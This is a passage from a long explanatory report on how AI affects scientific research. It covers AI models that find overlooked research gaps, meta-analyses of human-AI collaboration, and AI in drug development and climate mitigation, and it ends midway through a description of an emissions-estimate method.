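Specialisation also leaves gaps between fields. The information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, while another showed that fish oil thins blood. Nobody had suggested fish oil as a treatment, because no scientist worked in both fields. Later experiments supported the idea.

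Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a model to find such gaps automatically. It represents which scientists could plausibly reach which idea, and works as follows:

1. Link each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties mentioned in its title or abstract.
2. Start at a property, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity. Pick a random paper that mentions it, then a random author or material from that paper, then another paper involving that author or material, and so on. A step from one author to another stands for a conversation, and a step from an author to a material stands for that scientist's experience with it.
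3. Repeat this many times. Treat each of these random walks as a sentence and apply a method that normally learns which words belong together. Materials and properties that keep turning up in the same walks end up close to each other.
4. Rank the materials by how close they are to the property, and predict that scientists will discover the property in the top 50.

If two fields share no scientists, the walks rarely cross from one to the other, and neither do ideas.

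To test the model, Sourati and Evans gave it only papers from before a certain year and compared its predictions with what scientists published afterwards. For energy materials, with a 2001 cut-off, about twice as many predictions came true as with an earlier method that used only the text of papers. For new uses of approved drugs, the predictions were 43% more precise than those of the same model without data on authors. For COVID-19, 36% to 38% of the treatments it picked were in clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only method. But drugs enter trials because scientists find them promising, so this last result is evidence that the model can predict which drugs will interest scientists, but not that it can find cures.

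A model that predicts what scientists will do next can save them time, but they would have found most of the same things without it. Sourati and Evans therefore added a parameter, β, that can steer the model toward ideas scientists are less likely to reach on their own. β sets the balance between two scores for each possible link between a material and a property: the link's plausibility, based on the text of papers, and the number of steps between the material and the property in the network of authors and papers. At −1 the model picks the links most familiar to scientists, at 0 it uses only plausibility, and at 1 it picks the most remote links, regardless of plausibility.

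As Sourati and Evans raised β, scientists published fewer of the model's predictions, and usually later. That could mean the ideas were overlooked or that they were bad. To find out which, Sourati and Evans used theoretical calculations of how well each material should work, which existed for about 45% of the properties. The calculated quality held up until β reached about 0.4, while the chance that scientists would publish the idea fell much earlier. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3, where scientists were unlikely to think of the ideas soon but the ideas still looked good. In many cases, these ideas scored higher on average than real published discoveries.

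This is early work. A calculation can suggest that a compound will interact with the proteins involved in a disease, but not that the compound will cure anyone. The model also handles only simple pairs of a material and a property, and many scientific ideas don't have that form.

A follow-up paper, *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), found that the original approach breaks down in machine learning, where researchers publish so widely that almost any two ideas are within two steps of each other. The team instead trained one model to judge whether ideas fit together and another to judge whether any group of researchers is likely to combine them. Using only papers from before 2025, they selected less than 1% of the possible combinations of ideas, and these appeared in 2025 papers at 36 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, which would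 be the most useful to find, the best rate was only about three times chance.

Besold and colleagues had some of their system's predictions tested in the laboratory, though the system doesn't deliberately avoid ideas that many researchers are already pursuing. Biologists reviewed batches of its predictions about ageing and tested three, of which two were right. Both concern interactions between genes or proteins and might help in finding drugs. The result is encouraging, but three tests provide very little evidence about the accuracy of the other 1.5 million predictions.

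### Working together often makes results worse

People and AI can work poorly together even when their strengths are complementary. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

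When people chose between fixed options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations seemed to do better on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but there were only 34 of these results and the gain could be due to chance. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more than the type of task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

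One of the studies they included shows both effects with the same experimental design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

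In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so both did the whole task. Researchers decided in advance which parts the person and the AI would each do in only three of the experiments. The results are therefore mainly evidence against giving a person the final decision on everything, and provide little evidence about plans that split the work.

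In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images. They used AI agents to find and analyse the studies, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people alone or AI alone did better, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments could explain this. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, so always requiring a person to decide will reduce accuracy more than it does now.

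AI can also narrow the range of topics that science covers, even as it helps individual scientists. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and began leading projects 1.4 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than other papers, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. AI work was concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

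The range of topics is nearly 5% narrower in AI papers than in other papers. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, takes this to mean that science as a whole is narrowing by that much. But AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so the overall range can't have shrunk by nearly 5%. Most of the data also come from before chatbots. The finding is a warning about what might happen if most papers come to rely on AI.

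### What people can add when AI is better at everything

Even if AI became better than people at every research task, people could still increase total output. Economists explain this with comparative advantage. Suppose each project needs one analysis and one laboratory test. In a day, a person can do one analysis or one test, while an AI system with a robot can do 20 analyses or two tests.

- Working alone, the AI spends most of the day on tests and finishes 1.8 projects.
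- If a person joins and does only tests, they finish 2.7 projects between them.
- If the person does only analyses, they finish 1.9.

The person would finish half a project a day alone, but adds 0.9 projects a day to the AI's output by doing tests. This is because a test takes the AI as long as ten analyses, but takes the person only as long as one. If the person did analyses instead, they would add a tenth as much.

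The argument depends on the AI's time being scarce. Half a day of extra AI and robot time would also add 0.9 projects. Once that half-day costs less than a person's daily wage, the laboratory would do better to buy more AI and robot time. People could still add to output, but hiring them might be worthwhile only at wages below what they would accept.

People can also get in the way, most likely when they check the AI's results. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the wrong ones but mistakenly rejects 19 good ones (2% of 950), and spends half an hour on each result, or 500 hours in total. That may well be worthwhile. If the AI improves until only ten results are wrong, the same reviewer catches six of them, rejects about 20 good ones and still takes 500 hours. Even ignoring the time, checking every result would then make sense only if letting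 a wrong result through was more than three times as bad as losing a good one. It would be if the result was the dose of a drug, but probably not if it was a list of compounds that the laboratory will test anyway, where checking a small random sample would be enough.

Some of the best tasks to hand over to AI may be administrative. Requarth cites an estimate by Mike Lauer, a former official at the US National Institutes of Health, that American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration. If AI took over half of that, they would have about 40% more time for research. But part of the gain would disappear if everyone used the time to write more grant applications, since funders would have no more money to give out.

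### Signs of a bad division of labour

Unread results are the easiest sign to spot. Reading the 1.5 million predictions about ageing at one minute each would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. Leaving most of them unread does no harm if the best ones are at the top of the list, but three laboratory tests can't show whether they are. A research group could track the share of its AI's results that anyone has read, tested or used. If that share keeps falling, the group needs more testing or better ranking.

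Lost skills are harder to see, and the evidence so far is indirect. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 31% fewer junior scientists, an average of two instead of nearly three. If AI does the tasks beginners used to learn from, fewer people may be able to tell when it is wrong in twenty years' time. But the junior scientists who did use AI were more likely to go on to lead projects. The 2026 meta-analysis doesn't show whether people keep their skills. Laboratories could test this by planting known mistakes in AI output every year and recording how many the staff catch without help.

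The third sign is that researchers all pursue the same questions. Requarth mentions the fear of "scientific monocultures", in which researchers who rely on the same tools come to ask similar questions. This isn't inevitable, since in the study by Bao and colleagues, models that reason before answering proposed hypotheses as varied as those of the human authors, although simpler chat models proposed very similar ones. The tendency to choose subjects with plentiful data may be harder to avoid, because the supply of data affects which projects are practical as well as which ones come to mind. Funders would see this tendency in their grant applications if more proposals relied on the largest datasets and fewer people asked to collect data on subjects that have none.

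## Disease: from a discovery to a treated patient

A drug that works in the laboratory is still many years from reaching patients. Researchers have to test it on animals and then in three phases of trials on people, and a regulator has to approve it. AI can already do much of the desk work that comes before the trials. The benefit to patients depends on what share of the total time this work takes, and on whether AI can also make the trials succeed more often.

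### The path of a new drug

Getting a drug from early research to market usually takes 10 to 15 years, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). Three to six of those years pass before anyone takes the drug. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) puts the average for the whole process at 12 to 15 years. The table lists the steps, with trial costs and historical success rates from Santoro (2026).

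| Step | What happens | Cost and success rate | What more research capacity could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers choose something in the body, usually a protein, that a drug could act on to change the disease | | Speed up reading and analysis, though much of the evidence has to come from new experiments |
| Molecule | Chemists find a molecule that binds to the target and improve it | | Shorten this step a great deal |
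| Animal tests | Researchers check whether the drug is safe enough to try on people | | Speed up planning and analysis, but not the animals |
| Phase I | A small group of people take the drug, to test its safety and find the dose | About $4 million; about half succeed | Save some paperwork |
| Phase II | Patients take the drug in the first real test of whether it works | About $13 million; about 40% succeed | Improve the choice of drugs and patients |
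| Phase III | A much larger trial checks the benefit | $20 million, often far more | Help to find patients and hospitals |
| Approval | A regulator weighs the evidence | | Help to write and check the application |
| Delivery | Companies make the drug, health systems pay for it and doctors prescribe it | | Very little |

Trials are slow partly because many diseases progress slowly. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) points out that no amount of computing can make dementia progress faster.

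### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Suppose discovery takes five years, and trials and approval take eight. If AI cut discovery to one year, the whole process would take nine years instead of 13, and even instant discovery would leave eight years of trials and approval. Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years. That leaves little time for trials of this length, since a drug that AI found in the second year would reach patients only in the tenth.

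If companies start as many trials each year as before and the same share succeed, a shorter path brings each new drug four years earlier but doesn't increase the number that arrive each year. That is a large gain for people who would have fallen ill in those four years, but it happens only once. To get more drugs every year, companies have to run more trials or have a larger share succeed.

If 100 drugs enter Phase I and 50% succeed, 40% of those pass Phase II, and an assumed 50% of those that pass Phase II also pass Phase III, ten drugs make it through. The next table compares two improvements, each of which raises one success rate by half. It uses Santoro's costs, with $20 million for each Phase III trial.

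| | Phase II trials | Phase III trials | Successful drugs | Trial costs per successful drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 20 | 10 | $145 million |
| Phase I success rises from 50% to 75% | 75 | 30 | 15 | $132 million |
| Phase II success rises from 40% to 60% | 50 | 30 | 15 | $110 million |

Both changes yield 50% more drugs, but the extra drugs cost less when the improvement is in Phase II, because they come from the same Phase I and Phase II trials. Better results in Phase I send 25 more drugs into Phase II, where most of them fail.

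These costs are far below the $2.6 billion that Santoro gives for bringing one drug to market. His figure for Phase III is at the low end, and estimates of the total usually also include laboratory work and the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. That lost return is a good reason to develop drugs faster. At 10% a year, a dollar spent 13 years before a drug goes on sale has to bring in $3.45. Shortening the wait to nine years reduces that to $2.36. Faster discovery could therefore make it worthwhile for companies to develop some drugs they now turn down.

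Reducing failures still tends to save more than running fewer experiments. Szalay calculates in a chapter for the OECD that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step, such as from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. In the example above, the same change in all three trial phases would raise the number of successful drugs from 10 to about 19. Szalay makes an exception for the earliest phases of discovery, where running fewer experiments saves more.

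### Choosing the right target

Some drugs fail because of the molecule, which may damage the liver or never reach the right tissue. Others fail because acting on the target does nothing for the disease. Santoro argues that AI has largely solved the first problem but has done little about the second.

Suppose that half of all drug targets are right, and that drugs aimed at a right target succeed in Phase II 80% of the time while drugs aimed at a wrong one always fail. The overall success rate is then 40%. Perfect molecules would raise it only to 50%, because half of the targets would still be wrong. If researchers instead chose the right target three quarters of the time, the success rate would reach 60% with molecules no better than today's. If designing a molecule took one year instead of five, a drug aimed at a wrong target would still fail, but four years sooner.

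In an essay that Shaywitz discusses, Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, similarly argues that the industry has become good at making molecules but often aims them at the wrong targets. Companies also crowd around a few targets they trust. In 2024, about a quarter of the industry's drug-target pairs involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Over the previous decade, the number of drugs in development nearly doubled, but the number of new targets that companies took up each year fell sharply. Cheaper molecules could make the crowding worse, because adding another drug for a popular target is much easier than showing that a new target matters.

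Koller thinks biologists know too little for AI to work out the right targets from existing knowledge. She wants researchers to measure much more human biology, especially how cells respond to disturbances. Her review also includes other reasons why drugs fail to help patients, such as too little of the drug reaching the tissue or a badly designed trial. The split between bad molecules and bad targets is therefore too simple, but it is a reasonable guide to where AI has helped so far.

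### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how removing an early obstacle with AI can affect later steps. A protein's structure can show chemists where a drug might bind. Working out one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists had solved about 150,000 since the 1970s when DeepMind released free predictions for 365,000 proteins in July 2021. A year later, it had released predictions for nearly every known protein.

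Hill and Stein first asked whether biologists had stopped doing the experiments that AlphaFold seemed to make unnecessary. They counted the protein structures that biologists deposited in a public database from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of this period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so biologists weren't just finishing old projects. Biologists also didn't shift to proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts less confidently.

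Biologists used AlphaFold's predictions to make experiments easier. They can work out a protein's structure from the pattern that X-rays produce when they hit a crystal of it, and the work goes faster if they start from a similar structure. For proteins with no close relative among those with known structures, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the reported starting structures by the end of the study.

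There are good scientific reasons to keep experimenting. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which AlphaFold misplaced about 10% of the protein building blocks whose predicted positions had very high confidence scores. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a chemist may need to know its shape with a drug attached. Career incentives may also encourage these experiments, since structural biologists are skilled at them and good journals still publish them.

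To measure AlphaFold's effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared two groups among about 570,000 well-catalogued proteins. Around 7% already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about their shape. The rest had none, and if that had been a bottleneck, research on them should have grown faster after 2021 than research on the first group. For example, if papers on proteins without a structure grew by 50% and papers on the others by 25%, the relative increase would be 20% (1.5 divided by 1.25).

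The actual relative increase was 15 to 40%. It grew over time, passing 35% by 2024, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). One of the new papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, whose laboratory had spent years trying to understand how sperm and egg cells join. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein suggested that it and two others form a complex that recognises the egg. The team then confirmed this by experiment.

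The increase is relative, so some of it may come from biologists moving work from one group of proteins to the other. Papers on proteins without a structure were also increasing slightly relative to papers on the other group before AlphaFold, but an increase remains after Hill and Stein adjust for this trend.

Hill and Stein found no such change in early drug research. One of the first steps towards a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to a protein, and they counted published results of these tests. By 2024, the count had not clearly increased for the proteins that had lacked a structure. This result is much less certain than the one for basic research, because only 1% of the proteins had any such tests on record and drug companies keep much of this work private.

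Three years of free structures have not produced a visible rise in early drug research or any new medicines. Biologists had already spent decades solving the structures that matter most for disease, so the remaining proteins may be less useful as targets. Another possibility is that nobody yet knows what these proteins do in disease, and the extra basic research may eventually lead to drugs. If so, binding tests should increase first for the proteins that have gained the most new papers.

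### The record in trials

In 2024, Boston Consulting Group published the first systematic analysis of AI-derived drugs in clinical trials, which Santoro reports covered about two dozen molecules. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in Phase I, compared with about half of drugs historically, but only around 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is typical for the industry. The consultants estimated that if Phase III success rates stayed at their historical level, AI would roughly double a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%.

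In the example of 100 drugs, a Phase I success rate of 85% would produce 17 successful drugs instead of ten. But trial costs per successful drug would fall only from $145 million to about $129 million, because companies would pay for many more failed Phase II trials.

The sample is too small to be conclusive. For example, if ten drugs had finished Phase II and four had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The drugs in the sample also came from older AI systems. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth expects further improvement, especially in Phases II and III, because many companies are now using AI to understand what drives a disease.

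Recursion, a prominent AI drug company, dropped its leading AI-discovered drug in 2025 after early signs of a benefit did not hold up. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*). No AI-discovered drug had won approval when Santoro wrote in 2026.

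### Rentosertib

The most advanced test of whether AI can discover drugs is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease gradually scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it.

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose rentosertib's target and to design the molecule. One AI system ranked possible targets using data from scarred tissue, scientific papers and patents. It put a protein called TNIK at the top of one category, although few researchers had considered TNIK for this disease. A second system then generated and improved molecules that block TNIK. Going from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential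 in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that the first safety tests on people were complete 30 months after the search for a target began.

Insilico Medicine (2026) says its projects take 12 to 18 months on average to reach a drug candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional projects, a saving of one to three years. Santoro uses a longer traditional time of four to six years, which makes the saving look bigger.

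*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Phase IIa trial, a small, early Phase II trial. Each of the 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air someone can breathe out after a full breath. On average, this rose by 98 ml (95% confidence interval 11 to 186) in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml (interval from a fall of 116 to a rise of 76) in the 17 on placebo.

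This is promising but far from proof. The two groups differed by about 119 ml, and combining their intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to 250 ml for that difference, which includes no effect. Twelve weeks is also a short time in this disease. AJMC reports that seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Xu and colleagues say that treatment-related serious events were rare and about equally common in every group, but a larger trial will have to confirm that.

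That trial has begun. Insilico is skipping the larger Phase II trial that would normally come next and going straight to Phase III in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The company plans to enrol 320 patients, more than four times as many as before, and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines over a year, Respiratory Therapy reports. Skipping Phase II saves time if the drug works, but if it doesn't, a trial smaller than Phase III might have shown this more cheaply and with fewer patients at risk.

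The first patient in rentosertib's Phase III trial took the drug in September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine. Even that patient will not finish treatment until September 2027, so the trial can't provide the first real evidence on AI-designed drugs that Santoro expected by the end of 2026.

### A cancer vaccine with AI-chosen targets

A vaccine from Moderna and Merck, designed with some help from AI, has already succeeded in Phase III. It treats people who have had a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, surgically removed. Each patient gets a different vaccine. AI helps choose which abnormal proteins from the patient's tumour to include, and the vaccine trains the immune system to attack cells that carry them. Patients also receive Keytruda, an established drug that helps the immune system fight cancer.

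The trial had 1,137 patients, two thirds of whom were to receive the vaccine with Keytruda and the rest Keytruda without it, according to Space Daily's *Merck and Moderna's individualised mRNA melanoma vaccine just won a Phase 3* (2026). Merck (2026) reports that the vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42% (95% confidence interval 25% to 55%). After two years, an estimated 82.2% of patients who received the vaccine were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the others (EconoTimes, *INTerpath-001 Results Show 42% Lower Risk of Melanoma Recurrence or Death*, 2026). The vaccine therefore prevented a recurrence or death within two years in about one in eight of the patients who received it.

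This is much stronger evidence of a benefit to patients than there is so far for rentosertib. But it is weaker evidence of what AI can contribute. Human researchers developed the mRNA technology, the idea of using a tumour's own proteins in a vaccine, and Keytruda. The trial also compared the vaccine with no vaccine, so it can't show whether AI chose better proteins than a simpler method would have. To find that out, researchers would have to give some patients a vaccine with proteins chosen in another way.

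Even so, choosing the vaccine's targets is a good example of a job that suits AI. It has to be done separately for every patient, and quickly enough to treat them before the cancer returns. A team of human experts could hardly do this for hundreds of thousands of people a year.

### Why so little has reached patients

In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 perspective in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, Andreas Bender and colleagues call the evidence that AI has made a difference to patients "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz, a co-author, summarises their argument: raising success rates in trials, especially around Phase II, would help drug development most, yet much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because that area has plenty of data and quick tests.

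Besides binding to its target, a drug must reach the right tissue in a sufficient amount, leave most other proteins alone, be safe enough and improve the patient's health. Public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. If an AI system found another million such molecules, it's possible that none of them would be useful as drugs.

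The data are also less informative than their quantity suggests. A result from one type of cell at one dose may not hold in another cell type, in another laboratory or in a patient. Bender and colleagues describe a related problem in a collection of bitter and non-bitter substances, where a statistical method picked out pieces of sugar molecules as a sign of bitterness. Many natural substances are bitter and many carry sugars, so the sugars may accompany bitterness without causing it. This mistake is easy to suspect because we know that sugar tastes sweet, but a similar mistake about an obscure protein could go unnoticed until Phase II.

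Drug companies have adopted genomics, machines that test huge numbers of molecules, and other important advances, but the number of drugs they get for their money has not obviously improved. Jack Scannell, another co-author, points out that AI would have to succeed where all of these failed.

Part of the reply is that trials lag discovery by years, so the drugs that had finished Phase II by 2026 came from much weaker AI than today's. A project that started in December 2026 and went as fast as rentosertib would finish Phase I in mid-2029, and the first results on whether the drug works would come after that. The lack of approved drugs is therefore weak evidence about what current AI can do. It is stronger evidence against the promises of quick results. Primack and Rychlewski note that many of AI's supporters claimed it would shorten these timelines significantly.

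Newer models are far stronger at mathematics, programming and scientific calculation. Whether this helps with Phase II depends on whether the evidence needed to choose the right targets already exists. If it is spread across millions of papers and datasets, a model that reasons better might put it together, much as one of Insilico's systems did with TNIK. If nobody has made the necessary measurements, such a model can suggest which ones to make but can't replace them. Koller's argument is mainly about this second situation, and it probably holds for many brain diseases, where researchers can rarely examine living tissue and animals are a poor guide to people.

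But AI may not need a full explanation of a disease. Shaywitz accepts that a reliable pattern, human genetic evidence or a good laboratory model of the disease could predict whether a drug will help, even if nobody knows exactly why. The clearest test will be the Phase II success rate of drugs whose targets were chosen with recent AI. If it stays near 40% across a hundred or more of these drugs, the newer models have not solved the most important problem.

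### Changing how trials work

Trial rules can also change. Robert Nelsen, a biotechnology investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry needs regulatory reform as well as more data.

The US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), announced one such reform on 15 September 2026. Before testing a new drug on people, a company has to file an application with details of its animal tests, its manufacturing and the planned trial. More than a year passes on average between the company's first meeting with the FDA about the application and the final submission, according to Nguyen, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*. The pilot changes the process in two ways:

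- Companies work with a research institution that has experience in preparing these applications.
- The FDA reviews each part as soon as it is ready, instead of waiting for the complete application.

The FDA hopes to catch problems earlier and so put fewer trials on hold. It says first trials in people can take up to two years in the United States and are much faster in China and Australia. Applications to join the pilot closed on 30 October, so it is too early for results. In June the agency also clarified how much manufacturing data it needs at this stage, because some companies had been submitting more than necessary. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA estimates that companies can save 6 to 12 months by preparing only what it asks for.

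Saving one year would cut the 13-year path in the earlier example by 8%, and the nine-year path with faster discovery by 11%. That is worth having, and it doesn't depend on better AI. But the pilot covers only the period through the first trial in people, and most of the cost and many of the failures come later.

Faster recruitment can also shorten later trials, even if the disease progresses no faster. Suppose a trial treats each patient for one year but takes two years to recruit them all, so it lasts three years. Recruiting everyone in six months would cut it to 18 months. Shaywitz expects AI to help choose hospitals and find suitable patients. Bijan Salehizadeh, another investor whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, doubts that AI will help with much beyond the statistics and paperwork. He thinks the hard part is negotiating with hundreds or thousands of hospitals, enrolling patients there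 and monitoring the data. Much of that work involves dealings between people and institutions, and more researchers, human or artificial, would not necessarily speed it up.

Trials can also end sooner if researchers measure something that changes early. Rentosertib's trial measures lung capacity over a year, which is quicker than waiting to see which patients live longer. But researchers first have to show that the early change predicts the outcome patients care about, which usually means collecting data on both for years. A company that pays for this work also helps its competitors, who can use the same measure in their own trials. Shaywitz therefore sees a role for public funders and charities. Research capacity could also help researchers find better measures and analyse the data.

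More effective drugs would need shorter trials. In many kinds of trial, the number of patients required falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients to show that it works. Gardner (2026), in *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*, reports that the melanoma vaccine met its main goal at an early check that the companies had planned in advance. Shorter trials are another reason that choosing the right target could save more time than designing molecules faster.

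The supply of patients will still limit how many drugs companies can test. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates for a rare lung disease, their trials would draw on the same patients, and most candidates would have to wait or go untested.

Approval doesn't guarantee that patients get a drug either. Companies can mass-produce pills, but they have to make a personal cancer vaccine separately for each patient, using that patient's tumour data. The more AI tailors treatments to individuals, the more their benefits will depend on manufacturing and on who can pay. Companies also tend to develop drugs that will sell at high prices, such as cancer drugs, so many infectious diseases, including those of poor countries, get less research than their harm would justify.

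## Climate change: what still has to be invented and what has to be built

Many of the things that would slow climate change are already on sale, whereas someone with an incurable disease has to wait for a discovery. Solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electric cars all work, and some cost less than what they replace. How much AI research could help therefore depends on how much of the remaining problem is due to missing knowledge.

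Greenhouse gas emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, counting each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that would cause the same warming. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reposts text from the UN Environment Programme, describes a path that would probably limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, a cut of about 26 billion tonnes a year. Governments' latest pledges, carried out in full, would cut them by only 11–15%, or 6 to 9 billion tonnes, and a technology that leaves the laboratory in 2035 would come too late to close that gap.

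### Sorting emissions by what it takes to cut them

| What it takes | Examples | What more research could do |
|---|---|---|
| Building technology that works and is affordable | Solar and wind power, electric cars | Get more out of the same equipment, and help to plan grids |
| Making technology that works cheaper | Low-carbon cement and steel, hydrogen made without emissions | Find cheaper processes, which companies then have to test at full size |
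| Inventing what is missing | Fusion power, cheap removal of CO2 from the air | Shorten the search, though not the building of test plants |

The International Energy Agency's 2020 report *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario* attributed almost 35% of the cuts in energy-related CO2 up to 2070 to technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. Another 40% depended on technologies that had not yet reached the mass market, which leaves about a quarter for established products.

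The share of emissions cuts that depends on invention has since shrunk. In 2021 the IEA expected nearly half of the cuts needed in 2050 to come from technologies not yet on the market. By 2023 it had lowered this to around 35%, partly because products such as sodium-ion batteries had started to go on sale. Engineers and companies made this progress before AI could do much research. The 2023 figure covers a different period from the earlier 35% figure, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed after 2020.

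Power stations are the largest source of emissions, and cutting those emissions mostly requires building technology that already exists. They produce nearly 30% of the total, according to EU data reported by Argus Media, and power was the only sector whose emissions fell in 2025. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 that year. Even so, CO2 from fossil fuels and industry rose by 0.7%.

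Eric Toone of Breakthrough Energy, which Bill Gates founded to fund clean energy, said in a speech that we know how to decarbonise and that the question is the price, as reported in *Energy, prosperity, emissions, and innovation* (Stauffer, 2026). An AI analysis for his organisation put that price at about $7.5 trillion, or nearly 6% of the world's annual output. If that is a yearly cost, as the comparison with output suggests, it works out at about $130 per tonne of emissions. The variation around this average matters most for research, since some cuts save money and others cost many times more.

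### Inventing sooner or building faster

Suppose a sector emits 5 billion tonnes a year and no clean alternative exists. Without extra help, researchers will invent one in 15 years, and companies will then replace the old equipment at a steady rate over 20 years. The sector will emit 75 billion tonnes before the invention (5 × 15) and another 50 billion during the replacement (5 × 20 ÷ 2), when emissions average half their old level.

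| | Years until invention | Years to replace | Total emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 | 20 | 125 |
| Invention comes ten years earlier | 5 | 20 | 75 |
| Replacement takes half as long | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| Both | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Invention comes ten years earlier, but replacement takes twice as long | 5 | 40 | 125 |

Inventing the technology ten years earlier avoids 50 billion tonnes, and halving the replacement time avoids 25 billion. Each year saved before the invention avoids as much as two years saved afterwards, because the sector emits at its full rate until the technology exists. As the last row shows, if AI finds a technology early but it is so expensive or awkward that it spreads half as fast, total emissions don't change. Where the technology already exists, only the saving from faster replacement is still available.

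AI research can directly affect when a technology is invented, as long as there are laboratories to test the ideas it produces and money to build the first full-size plants. It affects how long the technology takes to replace existing equipment mainly through the technology's price and performance. That time also depends on how long existing power stations and furnaces last, how quickly builders can get permits and grid connections, and whether they can borrow the money.

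The early stages of developing an energy technology can take decades. Lithium-ion batteries began with publicly funded research in the 1970s, and the first patent came in 1981, according to the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026*. Governments paid for nearly all the early work on new kinds of geothermal energy from the 1970s to the 2010s, and large investments are only now following. If AI could shorten these stages by even ten years, the benefit would probably be enormous.

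Human-level AI would come too late for the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Deng and colleagues expect that by 2029 the world will have used up the CO2 budget for an even chance of staying below that level, and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN now regards a temporary breach as inevitable. Returning to 1.5°C afterwards means removing CO2 from the air on a huge scale, which nobody can yet do cheaply. New inventions could therefore affect how long the breach lasts more than whether it happens.

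### Where the estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes comes from

The best-known estimate of AI's possible contribution is by Stern, Romani and colleagues, in *Green and intelligent*, published in 2025. They calculate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, compared with a future based on the pledges governments have announced. Their method relies on S-curves, which describe how a new product usually spreads, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. It works roughly like this:

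1. Rate how affordable, attractive and accessible a clean product will be in 2035 without AI's help, each on a five-point scale from −2 to 2.
2. Combine the three ratings into one score, with weights that differ by sector. Price counts most for power stations.
3. Use an S-curve based on similar technologies in the past to convert the score into a market share.
4. Raise the ratings that AI might improve and find the new market share.
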